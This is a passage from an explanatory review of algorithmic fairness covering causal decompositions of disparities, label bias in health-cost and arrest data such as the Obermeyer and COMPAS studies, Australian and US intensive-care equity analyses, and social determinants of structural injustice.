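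An average can also hide discrimination. In an invented hiring example, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore recommend repeating the analysis within groups such as age bands. They also prove that training a model to satisfy demographic parity almost never removes all three effects, because one can similarly offset another.

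The last step is to decide which effects count as discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim borrow the business necessity defence from disparate impact law. The analyst has to list the variables that a decision-maker may legitimately use, because the software can't produce this list from the data. The list can include the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. Gaps that arise through the listed variables are excused, and the rest count against the decision-maker.

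### Ten points or thirty

Suppose a bank's records look like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a steady job | 80% | 40% |
| Approved, among those with a steady job | 90% | 80% |
| Approved, among those without one | 40% | 30% |
| Approved overall | 80% | 50% |

The overall gap is 30 points. The direct effect is the change in group 0's approval rate if its members kept their current jobs but the bank applied the approval rates it uses for group 1. The bank would then approve 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of group 0, which is 10 points more than it does now. Also giving group 0 the same jobs as group 1 would raise the figure to 80%, so the remaining 20 points come through jobs. The spurious effect is zero because the example has no confounders.

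Changing the jobs first and the approval rates second gives the same split, because the bank favours group 1 by 10 points whether or not an applicant has a steady job. If it favoured group 1 more strongly among applicants with steady jobs, the order would matter. In such cases, Plečko and Bareinboim average the results of the two orders.

How much of the gap is unfair depends on the history behind it. Suppose local employers refused to hire members of group 0 for decades. A bank that relies on steady employment when it lends then passes that exclusion on to its borrowers, and an analyst who thinks it shouldn't will count all 30 points as unfair. Suppose instead that people in group 0 had just as many offers of steady work, but many preferred to work for themselves. The path through jobs then looks acceptable, and only 10 points are unfair. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases,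 so the analyst has to learn which history is true from other sources, such as employment records, court cases or the people who applied for the jobs.

History alone may not settle the matter. The bank could admit that employers wronged group 0 and still say it has to consider income, because people without an income struggle to repay. Fazelpour and Lipton raised this problem of who should correct an injustice that someone else caused. The causal model at least separates the 10 points the bank produces through its own treatment of applicants from the 20 it passes on.

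The bank can easily fix the 10 points by using the same approval rates for both groups. Fixing the other 20 one applicant at a time is harder. Of every 100 people in group 0, 60 have no steady job. If everyone with a steady job in group 0 would also have had one in group 1, then 40 of those 60 would have had one in group 1, but the bank's records don't show which 40.

### Where the knowledge comes in

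An analyst makes several decisions before calculating anything, starting with which variables to include. If the analyst had left jobs out of the loan graph, all 30 points would have counted as the direct effect, and the bank would have looked three times as discriminatory. To include a variable, the analyst has to know that it matters and have data on it.

The next step is to place the arrows. Leaving one out is a factual claim about how a bank, a court or a labour market works, and someone who has worked in one is better placed to make that claim than a programmer who has only the data. Plečko and Bareinboim hope that causal graphs will give engineers a common language with lawyers, social scientists and policymakers, who could then object to a particular arrow.

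Classifying a variable as a confounder or a mediator can change whether a model counts as fair, and experts disagree on how to do it. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. Kusner and colleagues, in an example about policing, draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because of historically segregated housing. With that arrow, a model can't simply use neighbourhood as an input under their definition, counterfactual fairness. Without it, the model can use neighbourhood freely, because the definition only restricts what the sensitive attribute causes. Plečko and Bareinboim criticise the definition for this and count spurious effects separately, so that an analyst can still object to them. Loftus and colleagues had taken a different view in 2018, when discussing earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim that also counted spurious effects. They argued that if relying on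 a confounder is unfair, the analyst should treat it as another sensitive attribute.

Finally, someone has to judge which causal paths are fair, as with Berkeley's departments and the bank's use of jobs. According to Suk, the benefits of causal fairness depend on both an accurate graph and good reasons for the paths permitted. Sociotechnical critics could fairly say that these judgments bring back most of the questions they accused computer scientists of leaving out. A causal model doesn't answer those questions, but it makes them harder to overlook. If an analyst gets the graph wrong, the split of the disparity between paths will be precise but wrong, and experts are often unsure which graph is right.

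### Disadvantage that belongs to a place

Most causal definitions of fairness start from a personal characteristic, such as race or sex. Mhasawade and Chunara (2020), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, argue that this is too narrow, because some sensitive attributes belong to a person's surroundings. A neighbourhood's socioeconomic status, for example, can affect everyone who lives there. Mhasawade and Chunara criticise Silvia Chiappa's earlier path-specific fairness method for considering only individual attributes, and they work out when analysts can estimate the effects of individual and neighbourhood-level attributes together.

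The loan example shows what an analysis of individuals can miss. Suppose 85% of people in neighbourhoods with good transport have steady jobs, compared with 35% in other neighbourhoods, whichever group they belong to. If 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in neighbourhoods with good transport, then 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have steady jobs, as in the table. The gap in jobs between the groups is then due entirely to where people live.

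An analyst who considered only group membership would still find the 20 points that come through jobs, but would overlook the members of group 1 who live in badly connected neighbourhoods. The bank approves 57.5% of them, compared with 82.5% of group 1 in well-connected neighbourhoods, a 25-point gap that has nothing to do with their group. Treating neighbourhood as a sensitive attribute too would reveal the gap. It would also suggest better transport as a remedy, which no adjustment to the bank's model could provide.

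The estimates are harder to obtain because neighbourhood and group membership both influence individual characteristics, and the analyst has to separate their effects. In Mhasawade and Chunara's approach, the analyst also has to decide which features of a place count as sensitive.

### When enforcing a causal definition does harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that enforcing equal error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Goel and a colleague (2022) later made a similar argument about causal definitions in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college with a limited number of places, whose officials want more students to graduate and more to come from an under-represented racial group, but may disagree about how much diversity matters relative to graduation. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, enforcing any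 of several causal definitions leads to an admissions policy that all of these officials would reject in favour of another that needs no more places.

One of the definitions is a causal version of equalized odds. It requires the college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who wouldn't. Any policy that these officials could not improve on has a cut-off for each group. Matching the admission rates of applicants who would graduate ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The college has nothing left to adjust, so the rates for applicants who wouldn't graduate will match only by coincidence.

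Counterfactual fairness can even require the college to admit students by lottery. Suppose the college knows only each applicant's race and test score, and race affects scores through educational opportunities. Suppose also that the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 90%. Applicants with that chance must still have it after the analyst changes their race. But with a different race they might have got any of a wide range of scores, so 90% has to be the average chance across all those scores. Since no applicant has a chance above 90%, the average can reach 90% only if every one of those scores gives a 90% chance. The same reasoning extends to everyone else, so all applicants must have the same chance of admission. If the college also knew their ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

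An example with invented numbers shows why nobody running the college would want a lottery. There are 60 places and 100 applicants from each group. In group 1, 60 applicants are well prepared, and in group 0, 30 are. Well-prepared students have a 90% chance of graduating, and the others have a 50% chance. A lottery would admit about 30 people from each group, and about 41 of the 60 would graduate. The college could instead admit all 30 well-prepared applicants from group 0, one other applicant from that group, and 29 well-prepared applicants from group 1. It would then have more students from group 0 (31) and more graduates (about 54) than under the lottery.

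The theorems assume that the officials agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They also assume that the value officials place on applicants varies smoothly, without large numbers of people tied at the same level. Even then, the result holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants, so rare exceptions are possible. A weaker definition, which requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated, can be compatible with a good policy, though not in the paper's main example.

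The lottery result also depends on how race affects scores. If race changes everyone's score by the same amount, as in the formula 60 + 10A + U, the college can set group 0's cut-off 10 points lower and satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice, which seems right because the effects of schooling vary so much. Some versions of path-specific fairness avoid the lottery by comparing broader categories of applicants, but they usually still lead to policies that the officials could improve on.

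Defenders of causal fairness have several possible replies. The officials would all prefer a different policy, but the applicants may not. In the example, the lottery admits about 33 less-prepared students and the alternative admits one, so dozens would lose a place. The officials also care only about results. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence admission might accept fewer graduates to avoid it, although a lottery would be a large sacrifice. The alternative also uses a different cut-off for each group, which a college can't adopt if the law forbids it.

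The objection is much weaker against using causal models to explain a disparity. Loftus and colleagues distinguish that task from building a fair predictor, and a bank can learn that 10 points of its 30-point disparity are direct without forcing any effect to zero. Nilforoshan and colleagues don't reject causal reasoning. They want decision-makers to choose the policy with the best expected consequences, and predicting what admission will do for an applicant is a causal problem. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate these effects and to find out what people value. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, admitting one more student from the under-represented group is valued at a quarter of a graduate, a number that a real college would have to choose for itself.

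## Do the data hide the disparities that matter?

Causal models, like fairness metrics, use recorded data, which can be less accurate for one group than for another. Sociotechnical critics argue that anyone who computes a metric without knowing how people produced the records can miss the disparities that matter.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 30 who need medical care. People in group a can see a doctor easily, so the local clinic's records list all 30. In group b, half of those who need care have never had an appointment, so the records list only 15. A model learns to predict the records perfectly:

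| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 30 | 30 |
| People recorded as needing care | 30 | 15 |
| People the model flags | 30 | 15 |
| True positive rate, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, according to the records | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value, according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those who need care whom the model flags | 100% | 50% |

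The model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity on the data, but it misses half the people in group b who need care. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because this one already reproduces the records without error. Predictive parity would hold even if the model were checked against actual need, since everyone it flags does need care.

The model violates demographic parity because it flags 30% of one group and 15% of group b. But the same figures would appear if group b were healthier, and then there would be nothing to correct. Enforcing parity also wouldn't find many of the people whose need went unrecorded. If the clinic picked another 15 people at random from the 85 in group b with no recorded need, only two or three would probably need care.

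### Two assumptions about records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the characteristics a decision-maker would like to use from the measurements available. A college might want to admit students with grit but have only applicants' answers to a survey about it. Since nobody can observe the characteristics directly, any claim about fairness depends on an assumption about how they relate to the measurements.

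One common assumption about data is "what you see is what you get", meaning that measurements closely match the characteristics they are meant to capture. Another is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups are alike in those characteristics, so any large gap between them in the data is an error. In a moral version of this second assumption, the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, so the decision-maker should ignore the difference.

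Someone who makes the first assumption will find no fault with the clinic's model, while someone who makes the second will conclude that it missed 15 people. Friedler and colleagues proved that each assumption justifies a different method. If the measurements are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly, although any yes-or-no decision will separate some people who are almost identical. If the groups are actually alike, giving them similar decisions avoids discrimination. Each method can go wrong under the other assumption.

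Both assumptions can also be false. If 20 people in group b needed care, the records would exaggerate a real difference, and equal selection rates would overcorrect for it. A clinic can't tell from the records alone which of these situations it is in.

### Testing a measurement

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend to computer scientists the methods that social scientists have long used to check measurements of things they can't observe. Jacobs and Wallach call an abstract quantity such as need for care a "construct", which researchers infer from something they can observe. They argue that many of the harms in this field come from confusing the construct with its measurement.

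One check is reliability, which means getting the same result again if nothing has changed. A model that rated teachers by their students' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year.

The other check is construct validity, or how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. One aspect is content validity, which is whether the measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. The clinic's records don't meet this standard because they also reflect access to doctors. Another aspect is agreement with established measures, though this can give false reassurance. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests to stand for crimes, because they share that weakness.

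Jacobs and Wallach also judge a measurement by the consequences of using it. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on records they held back during training. This test wouldn't reveal the clinic's problem, because the held-back records would omit the same people. Finding the problem requires a second source of information about who needs care.

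### Health costs as a measure of health

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

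The software didn't use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, on the assumption that the people who need the most care cost the most. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with a median score, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

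The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimates how ill Black patients are. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have struggled to get transport, childcare or time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes may matter too. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

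Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, and the Black share rose to 46.5%. That is a measure of the bias, and no working tool produced it. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label, with these results for the patients in the top 3% of scores:

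| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those it selected. The model got better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation compared patients' actual conditions, which a working tool has to predict.

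Doctors corrected little of the original tool's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the same number of patients with the worst predicted health.

### A metric found the gap

Obermeyer and colleagues found this disparity with a calibration test, comparing patients with the same score. The software roughly passes the test when the outcome is cost and fails when it is illness. In the clinic example, equalized odds would also reveal the problem if somebody surveyed both groups and used the answers as the label.

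The case strongly supports the critics' claim that a metric can mislead people who don't know how the data arose. It is also evidence against the stronger claim that formal metrics can't detect such disparities. But the researchers first had to suspect that cost was a poor measure of need, and then needed access that outsiders seldom get, both to the software's predictions and to medical records.

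The better label counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has recorded. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap at equal scores is wider than the measured gap of one condition. The programme also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help, and changing the label didn't test that assumption.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers began working with the company on a better version. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, write that revising the algorithm addressed the disparity. The published figures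 support a weaker claim, because they come from an experiment and part of the gap remained.

Other researchers have since used the case to test ways of catching a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels from the records of only 1,024 patients. The tool could choose only among labels that had already been collected.

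### The same entry can mean different things

Features can be as misleading as labels. In *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026) used family doctors' records for 112,872 people in the Netherlands to predict who would go into hospital the following year. Their main model missed 34.9% of admissions among patients with a non-Western migration background and 33.3% among those with a Dutch background. This gap was small, and some other metrics slightly favoured the non-Western group.

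The researchers then trained a separate model for each group and compared how individual diagnoses affected the predictions. A recorded cancer raised the predicted risk of hospital admission more for non-Western patients. One possible reason is that these patients attend screening less often and so have more advanced cancer by the time of diagnosis. If so, the same entry in the records indicates a more serious illness for non-Western patients, and the standard metrics don't show this.

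This is weak evidence of a hidden disparity. Parsons and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not test the screening explanation. Their models also predicted poorly, as fewer than one in five flagged patients went into hospital. The study is more useful for finding questions to ask doctors.

### What arrest records leave out

In criminal justice there is seldom a better record to check against. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, reviewed the data behind pretrial risk assessments, including the COMPAS data that ProPublica published. They found problems with every kind of variable:

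- **Outcomes.** Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Some researchers treat arrests for violent crime as unbiased, but those also vary with race.
- **Race.** In one study, officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently, except for people they recorded as Black.
- **Criminal history.** Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalled that three past arrests suggested little about a Black man there, because the police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. Three arrests on a white man's record suggested something serious.
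- **Who is in the data.** Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. If judges detain people of different races by different standards, the released defendants aren't comparable either.

More data can make such problems worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that adding a feature can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime less accurate. Suppose half of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit crimes, and everyone keeps behaving as before. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, police arrest 80% of offenders and 20% of everyone else. In the other, they arrest 40% of offenders and 5% of everyone else.

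Among people with an arrest on record, 80% are offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood, compared with 89% in the other. But the police will rearrest 68% of people with a record in the heavily policed neighbourhood and only 36% in the other. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore give higher scores to people with a record in the heavily policed neighbourhood, even though they are less likely to offend. Removing neighbourhood from the model would make it better at predicting crimes, though worse at predicting arrests.

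Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general rule for models whose predictions are linear in the added feature. Analysts should leave the feature out if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. They can check the first association in the data, but usually have to make an assumption about the second. If the label's errors are purely random, extra features generally do no harm. The result also matters for Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument that courts should apply one risk threshold to everyone, because that argument depends on estimates of the risk of crime, not of arrest.

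For some offences, researchers have found evidence of offending that is independent of police records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people were speeding, and found that ticketing still varied by neighbourhood after accounting for differences in speeding. Researchers have no similar evidence for burglary and assault, though surveys that ask people about their own offences can help.

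Analysts without independent evidence of the missing crimes can recalculate a metric under different assumptions about them, as Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) suggest in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. In ProPublica's data, the positive predictive value was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. If one in ten of the white defendants without a new arrest had reoffended, regardless of score, and none of the Black defendants without a new arrest had, the positive predictive value for white defendants would also be 63%. If one in five had, it would be 67%. So even the finding that COMPAS came close to predictive parity depends on what one assumes about crimes missing from the data.

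### Why these data make poor benchmarks

Researchers often use the COMPAS data to compare new fairness methods, with little interest in the courts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* called it perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. Bao and colleagues argue that such comparisons are misleading, because a method that performs best when measured against recorded arrests may not do so against actual crimes. Some papers even add artificial errors to the data to test their methods, as if the original records were correct. One member of Bao's team had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as "positive".

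Bao and colleagues advise researchers to use well-designed simulations, where they know the true outcomes, for general tests, and to work with criminologists on questions about courts. But a paper that omits a standard dataset risks rejection, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment reviewers request. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticisms and still reports results on the COMPAS data so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one.

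## Two health studies that built in known disparities

Bao and colleagues advised researchers who study courts to work with criminologists. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in medicine, with a team that included intensive care doctors, an ethicist and Indigenous health researchers. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, they used a causal model to study why death rates in intensive care units (ICUs) differ between minority patients and others. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Zeyu Tang and colleagues object to causal analyses that start from a person's race, because they want researchers to measure the conditions of places directly.

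### Opposite gaps with the same components

Most of the ICU data come from a registry that covers 98% of Australian units. It supplied data on 1,035,890 patients from 2018 to 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The rest come from one Boston hospital, with 38,844 patients from 2008 to 2019, of whom 4,640 were African American and the others white.

In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous patients died in hospital, compared with 7.5% of other patients. In Boston, 6.9% of African American patients died, compared with 7.7% of white patients. From these rates alone, minority patients appear to do slightly worse in Australia and slightly better in Boston.

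Plečko and colleagues split each gap using the Standard Fairness Model. They treated age and sex as confounders, along with an index of each postcode's socioeconomic status in the Australian data. The mediators were chronic illness, the reason for admission and how ill the patient was on arrival. In percentage points, with the minority's death rate subtracted from the majority's, the results were:

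| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Through confounders | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Through mediators (indirect) | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total gap | −0.4 | +0.8 |

A positive number favours minority patients. Each component has the same sign in both countries, so the totals differ only because the components differ in size.

The confounders favour minority patients mainly because these patients were younger, and younger patients survive more often. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and African American patients were 6.3 years younger than white ones. Indigenous patients also tended to live in poorer postcodes, which raises the risk of death, but the effect of age was larger. This is hard to call an advantage, since the median Indigenous patient was 50 and the likely reasons for needing intensive care so early are chronic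 illness and poor access to doctors.

The indirect effect works against minority patients because they arrived in worse circumstances. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients were admitted for medical rather than surgical reasons, compared with 45% of others. The figures in Boston were 75% and 60%. Minority patients were also less likely to have a planned admission and had worse underlying health. After adjustment for age, Indigenous patients were more severely ill on arrival, though severity did not clearly differ in Boston.

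That leaves the direct effect. Among patients alike in everything the model included, minority patients were more likely to survive.

### Why would a disadvantaged group survive more often?

Plečko and colleagues thought a biological explanation unlikely. The effect appeared among medical patients but not surgical ones, whereas a biological difference would probably show up in both. Indigenous Australians and African Americans also have very different ancestry. Unrecorded poverty doesn't explain the effect either, since poverty tends to raise patients' risk of death, and accounting for it would probably make the effect larger.

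The explanation they favour comes from earlier health services research, which found that minority groups have worse access to primary care. A doctor who treats an infection early or keeps a patient's diabetes under control can prevent a stay in intensive care. Without that care, people with milder, preventable illnesses may "tip over" into the ICU, where they lower the average death rate.

Suppose that in each of two towns, 40 people become critically ill whatever their doctors do, and 10 of them die. One town has too few doctors, so another 60 people there enter the ICU with complications that earlier treatment would have prevented, and 3 of them die. That town's ICU has a death rate of 13%, compared with 25% in the other town, even though three more people died there. Because the analysis compares patients with similar records, the extra admissions could produce a direct effect only if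 recorded severity doesn't fully reflect the difference between the two kinds of patient.

The researchers couldn't test this idea with the registry alone, because it contains only people who reached an ICU, so they added census counts of the population. They found that Indigenous people were 2.82 times as likely as other Australians of the same age to enter intensive care for a medical reason, 1.79 times as likely to enter it after emergency surgery, and 14% less likely to enter it after planned surgery. Earlier estimates were much lower. *Equity for Indigenous Australians in intensive care* (Secombe, Brown and colleagues, 2019) put the overall admission rate at 1.2 times the expected rate, but an overall rate combines planned operations with emergencies.

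The researchers then divided patients into 12 cells by four age bands and three types of admission. In cells where Indigenous people had a larger excess of admissions, they also tended to have a larger survival advantage. The correlation was moderate (0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68).

Readmissions fit the same explanation, since patients without a regular doctor might keep returning to intensive care, while patients with some hidden physical advantage should not. Among patients who left hospital alive, minority patients in both countries were more likely to return. In Australia, this pattern closely followed the excess in first admissions, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 12 cells.

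The team used the admission figures to build a monitoring tool, the Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar, which maps how much more likely Indigenous residents of each area are to enter intensive care than their neighbours, adjusted for age. The map's bands range from an excess risk of under 10% to one of over 200%. In parts of outback Western Australia, Indigenous people were ten times as likely to enter intensive care. Health officials could use the map to decide where to check for a lack of clinics, but it can't show that a lack of clinics causes the excess risk.

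### What the registry could not supply

The decomposition is a calculation, but nearly every step around it required knowledge from outside the registry. The researchers had to decide that age was a confounder and chronic illness a mediator. They also had to recognise that a survival advantage was suspicious in a group with poor access to care, and that the missing people were those who never reached an ICU. They tested this explanation with census data. An analyst with only the registry and the software could have concluded that being Indigenous protects people in intensive care. Plečko and colleagues warn that the sign of an effect doesn't settle whether a group suffers discrimination.

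Poor access to primary care remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure it. They also lacked figures on how common each disease is. If Indigenous people have more serious illness, they will enter intensive care more often even with equally good doctors. One possible check is to compare the Radar with *Preventable hospitalisations*, an official Australian measure of hospital stays that vaccination or timely treatment could have avoided. It recorded 53 such stays per 1,000 First Nations people from July 2019 to June 2021.

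A bigger problem is that the direct effect may not exist. *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people* (Secombe, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had analysed 330,712 admissions from the same registry, and Paul Secombe and David Pilcher worked on both studies. After adjusting for age, diagnosis, severity and socioeconomic status, it found that Indigenous patients had 11% higher odds of dying in hospital, with a confidence interval from 1% to 22%. Roughly the same comparison gave Indigenous patients an advantage in the later study.

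The two studies cover different years and exclude different patients. The earlier one also removed age from the severity score and allowed for differences between hospitals. Any of these choices might explain the reversal, and until someone finds out which, the "protective" effect is weak support for a theory. The evidence for the excess of medical admissions is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the decomposition. The earlier study also followed patients after discharge. Twelve months after admission, Indigenous patients' odds of having died were 24% higher, so an analysis limited to the hospital stay misses part of the harm.

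The severity scores are another weak point. For the Boston patients, the researchers used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) reports that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group in US data, most notably among Black and Hispanic patients. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021) found slightly lower odds of death for Black patients than for white patients with the same score. If a score exaggerates how ill Black patients are, they will seem to survive unusually well. That pattern could therefore come from a fault in the score or from milder cases being admitted to the ICU. A hospital that rations beds by a faulty score could wrongly treat Black patients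 as less likely to survive.

A newer version of the score may not have this problem. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) tested it on the same Boston database and found that its predictions were about equally well calibrated for each recorded racial group. But a comparison of Black and white patients leaves out the 14.3% of patients with no recorded race, 14.1% of whom died in the ICU, about twice the overall rate.

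### What counts as a social determinant

Tang and colleagues, who published their position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, would put the missing clinics at the centre of the analysis. They want researchers to measure the conditions through which structural injustice works. They call these conditions social determinants, and define them with three tests:

- The variable describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, school or legal jurisdiction, and everyone in that context shares its value.
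- Social forces, such as funding or policy, account for much of the variation between contexts. Pollution can qualify, because where it ends up depends partly on such forces.
- If the variable summarises the people in a context, someone must have drawn the boundaries without reference to those people's characteristics.

Race, housing and postcodes are hard to separate in the United States because of redlining, the practice of marking out Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for loans. The definition sorts the tangled variables like this:

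| Variable | Describes a context? | Social content? | Independent boundaries? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant's race | No | – | – | Sensitive attribute |
| Zip code | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for race |
| Racial make-up of a zip code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

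A zip code does not meet this definition because it is only a label for delivering mail. It can stand in for real conditions, such as the schools or the air in an area, but a government can improve only those conditions, not the zip code itself. The causal models discussed earlier differ in whether they treat zip code as a confounder or as something that race influences. Under this definition, they should replace it with the conditions it stands for.

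The third test is less convincing. It treats the racial make-up of a redlined district as a proxy for race and that of a zip code area as a social determinant, because the people who drew redlining maps looked at residents' race and the postal service did not. But segregation affected who lives in both, so the racial make-up of a zip code area isn't independent of discrimination even if its boundaries are neutral.

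Researchers already have ways to measure many of these conditions. The Area Deprivation Index ranks American neighbourhoods by socioeconomic disadvantage. The Child Opportunity Index measures local resources that matter for children's development, and the Index of Concentration at the Extremes measures how far an area separates the privileged from the deprived. Fairness researchers rarely use these measures. Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods, has no addresses, and researchers who used a dataset on crime in American communities dropped the locations it contained.

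### Differences within one group

Tang and colleagues combined the deprivation index with 2023 census data from California to show differences that race and sex alone don't capture. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A metric that treats African American women as one group would average across this twofold difference in income.

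This doesn't show that the areas caused the difference. People with low incomes often have to live where housing is cheap, and an index of socioeconomic disadvantage will be worse where residents earn little. The areas are also large, with at least 100,000 residents each.

In a second, more convincing analysis, the researchers trained a model to predict income while enforcing demographic parity by race. The overall gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions fell from 13 percentage points to 1.2, but within the most deprived areas it was still 11.1 points. Adding the deprivation index as a feature widened that gap to 17.6 points, although with another type of model the index narrowed it from 9.4 points to 4.8. Giving a model information about places is therefore not enough, and auditors also have to report its results place by place.

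### Quotas in a rich region and a poor one

The paper's main theorem concerns a selective college that reserves places for an under-represented minority. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, and minority applicants are more likely than majority applicants to come from the poor region. Within each region, academic preparation doesn't depend on race. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared, meaning that at least as large a share of them reaches any given score. Under these assumptions, the quota can set a higher bar for a majority applicant from the poor region than for a minority applicant from the rich one, even though the minority applicant had better schools.

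Suppose a college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from the minority. A proportional share would be 20 places, and the quota doubles it to 40. The college then admits the top 20% of minority applicants and the top 7.5% of majority applicants in each region. If the top 7.5% in the poor region starts at a score of 80, and 12% of applicants in the rich region reach 80, the college has to accept scores below 80 to admit 20% of the minority applicants there. A majority applicant from the poor region therefore needs a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich one.

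If the poor region's schools were worse, its top 7.5% might start at 70, a score that 25% of the rich region's applicants reach. To admit only 20% of minority applicants from the rich region, the college would then need a cut-off there above 70, and the unfairness would disappear. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the quota is more likely to wrong poor majority applicants as the regions become more equal. A larger quota makes this even more likely.

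The proof of the paradox relies on an unlisted assumption that the college admits the same percentage of each racial group from both regions. Such a college already makes a large allowance for poor schools, and the allowance grows as the schools get worse. If it used one cut-off for each racial group instead, a majority applicant from the poor region would need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich one, no matter how unequal the regions were. The paradox therefore doesn't hold, though the familiar worry that racial quotas can overlook poor members of the majority remains.

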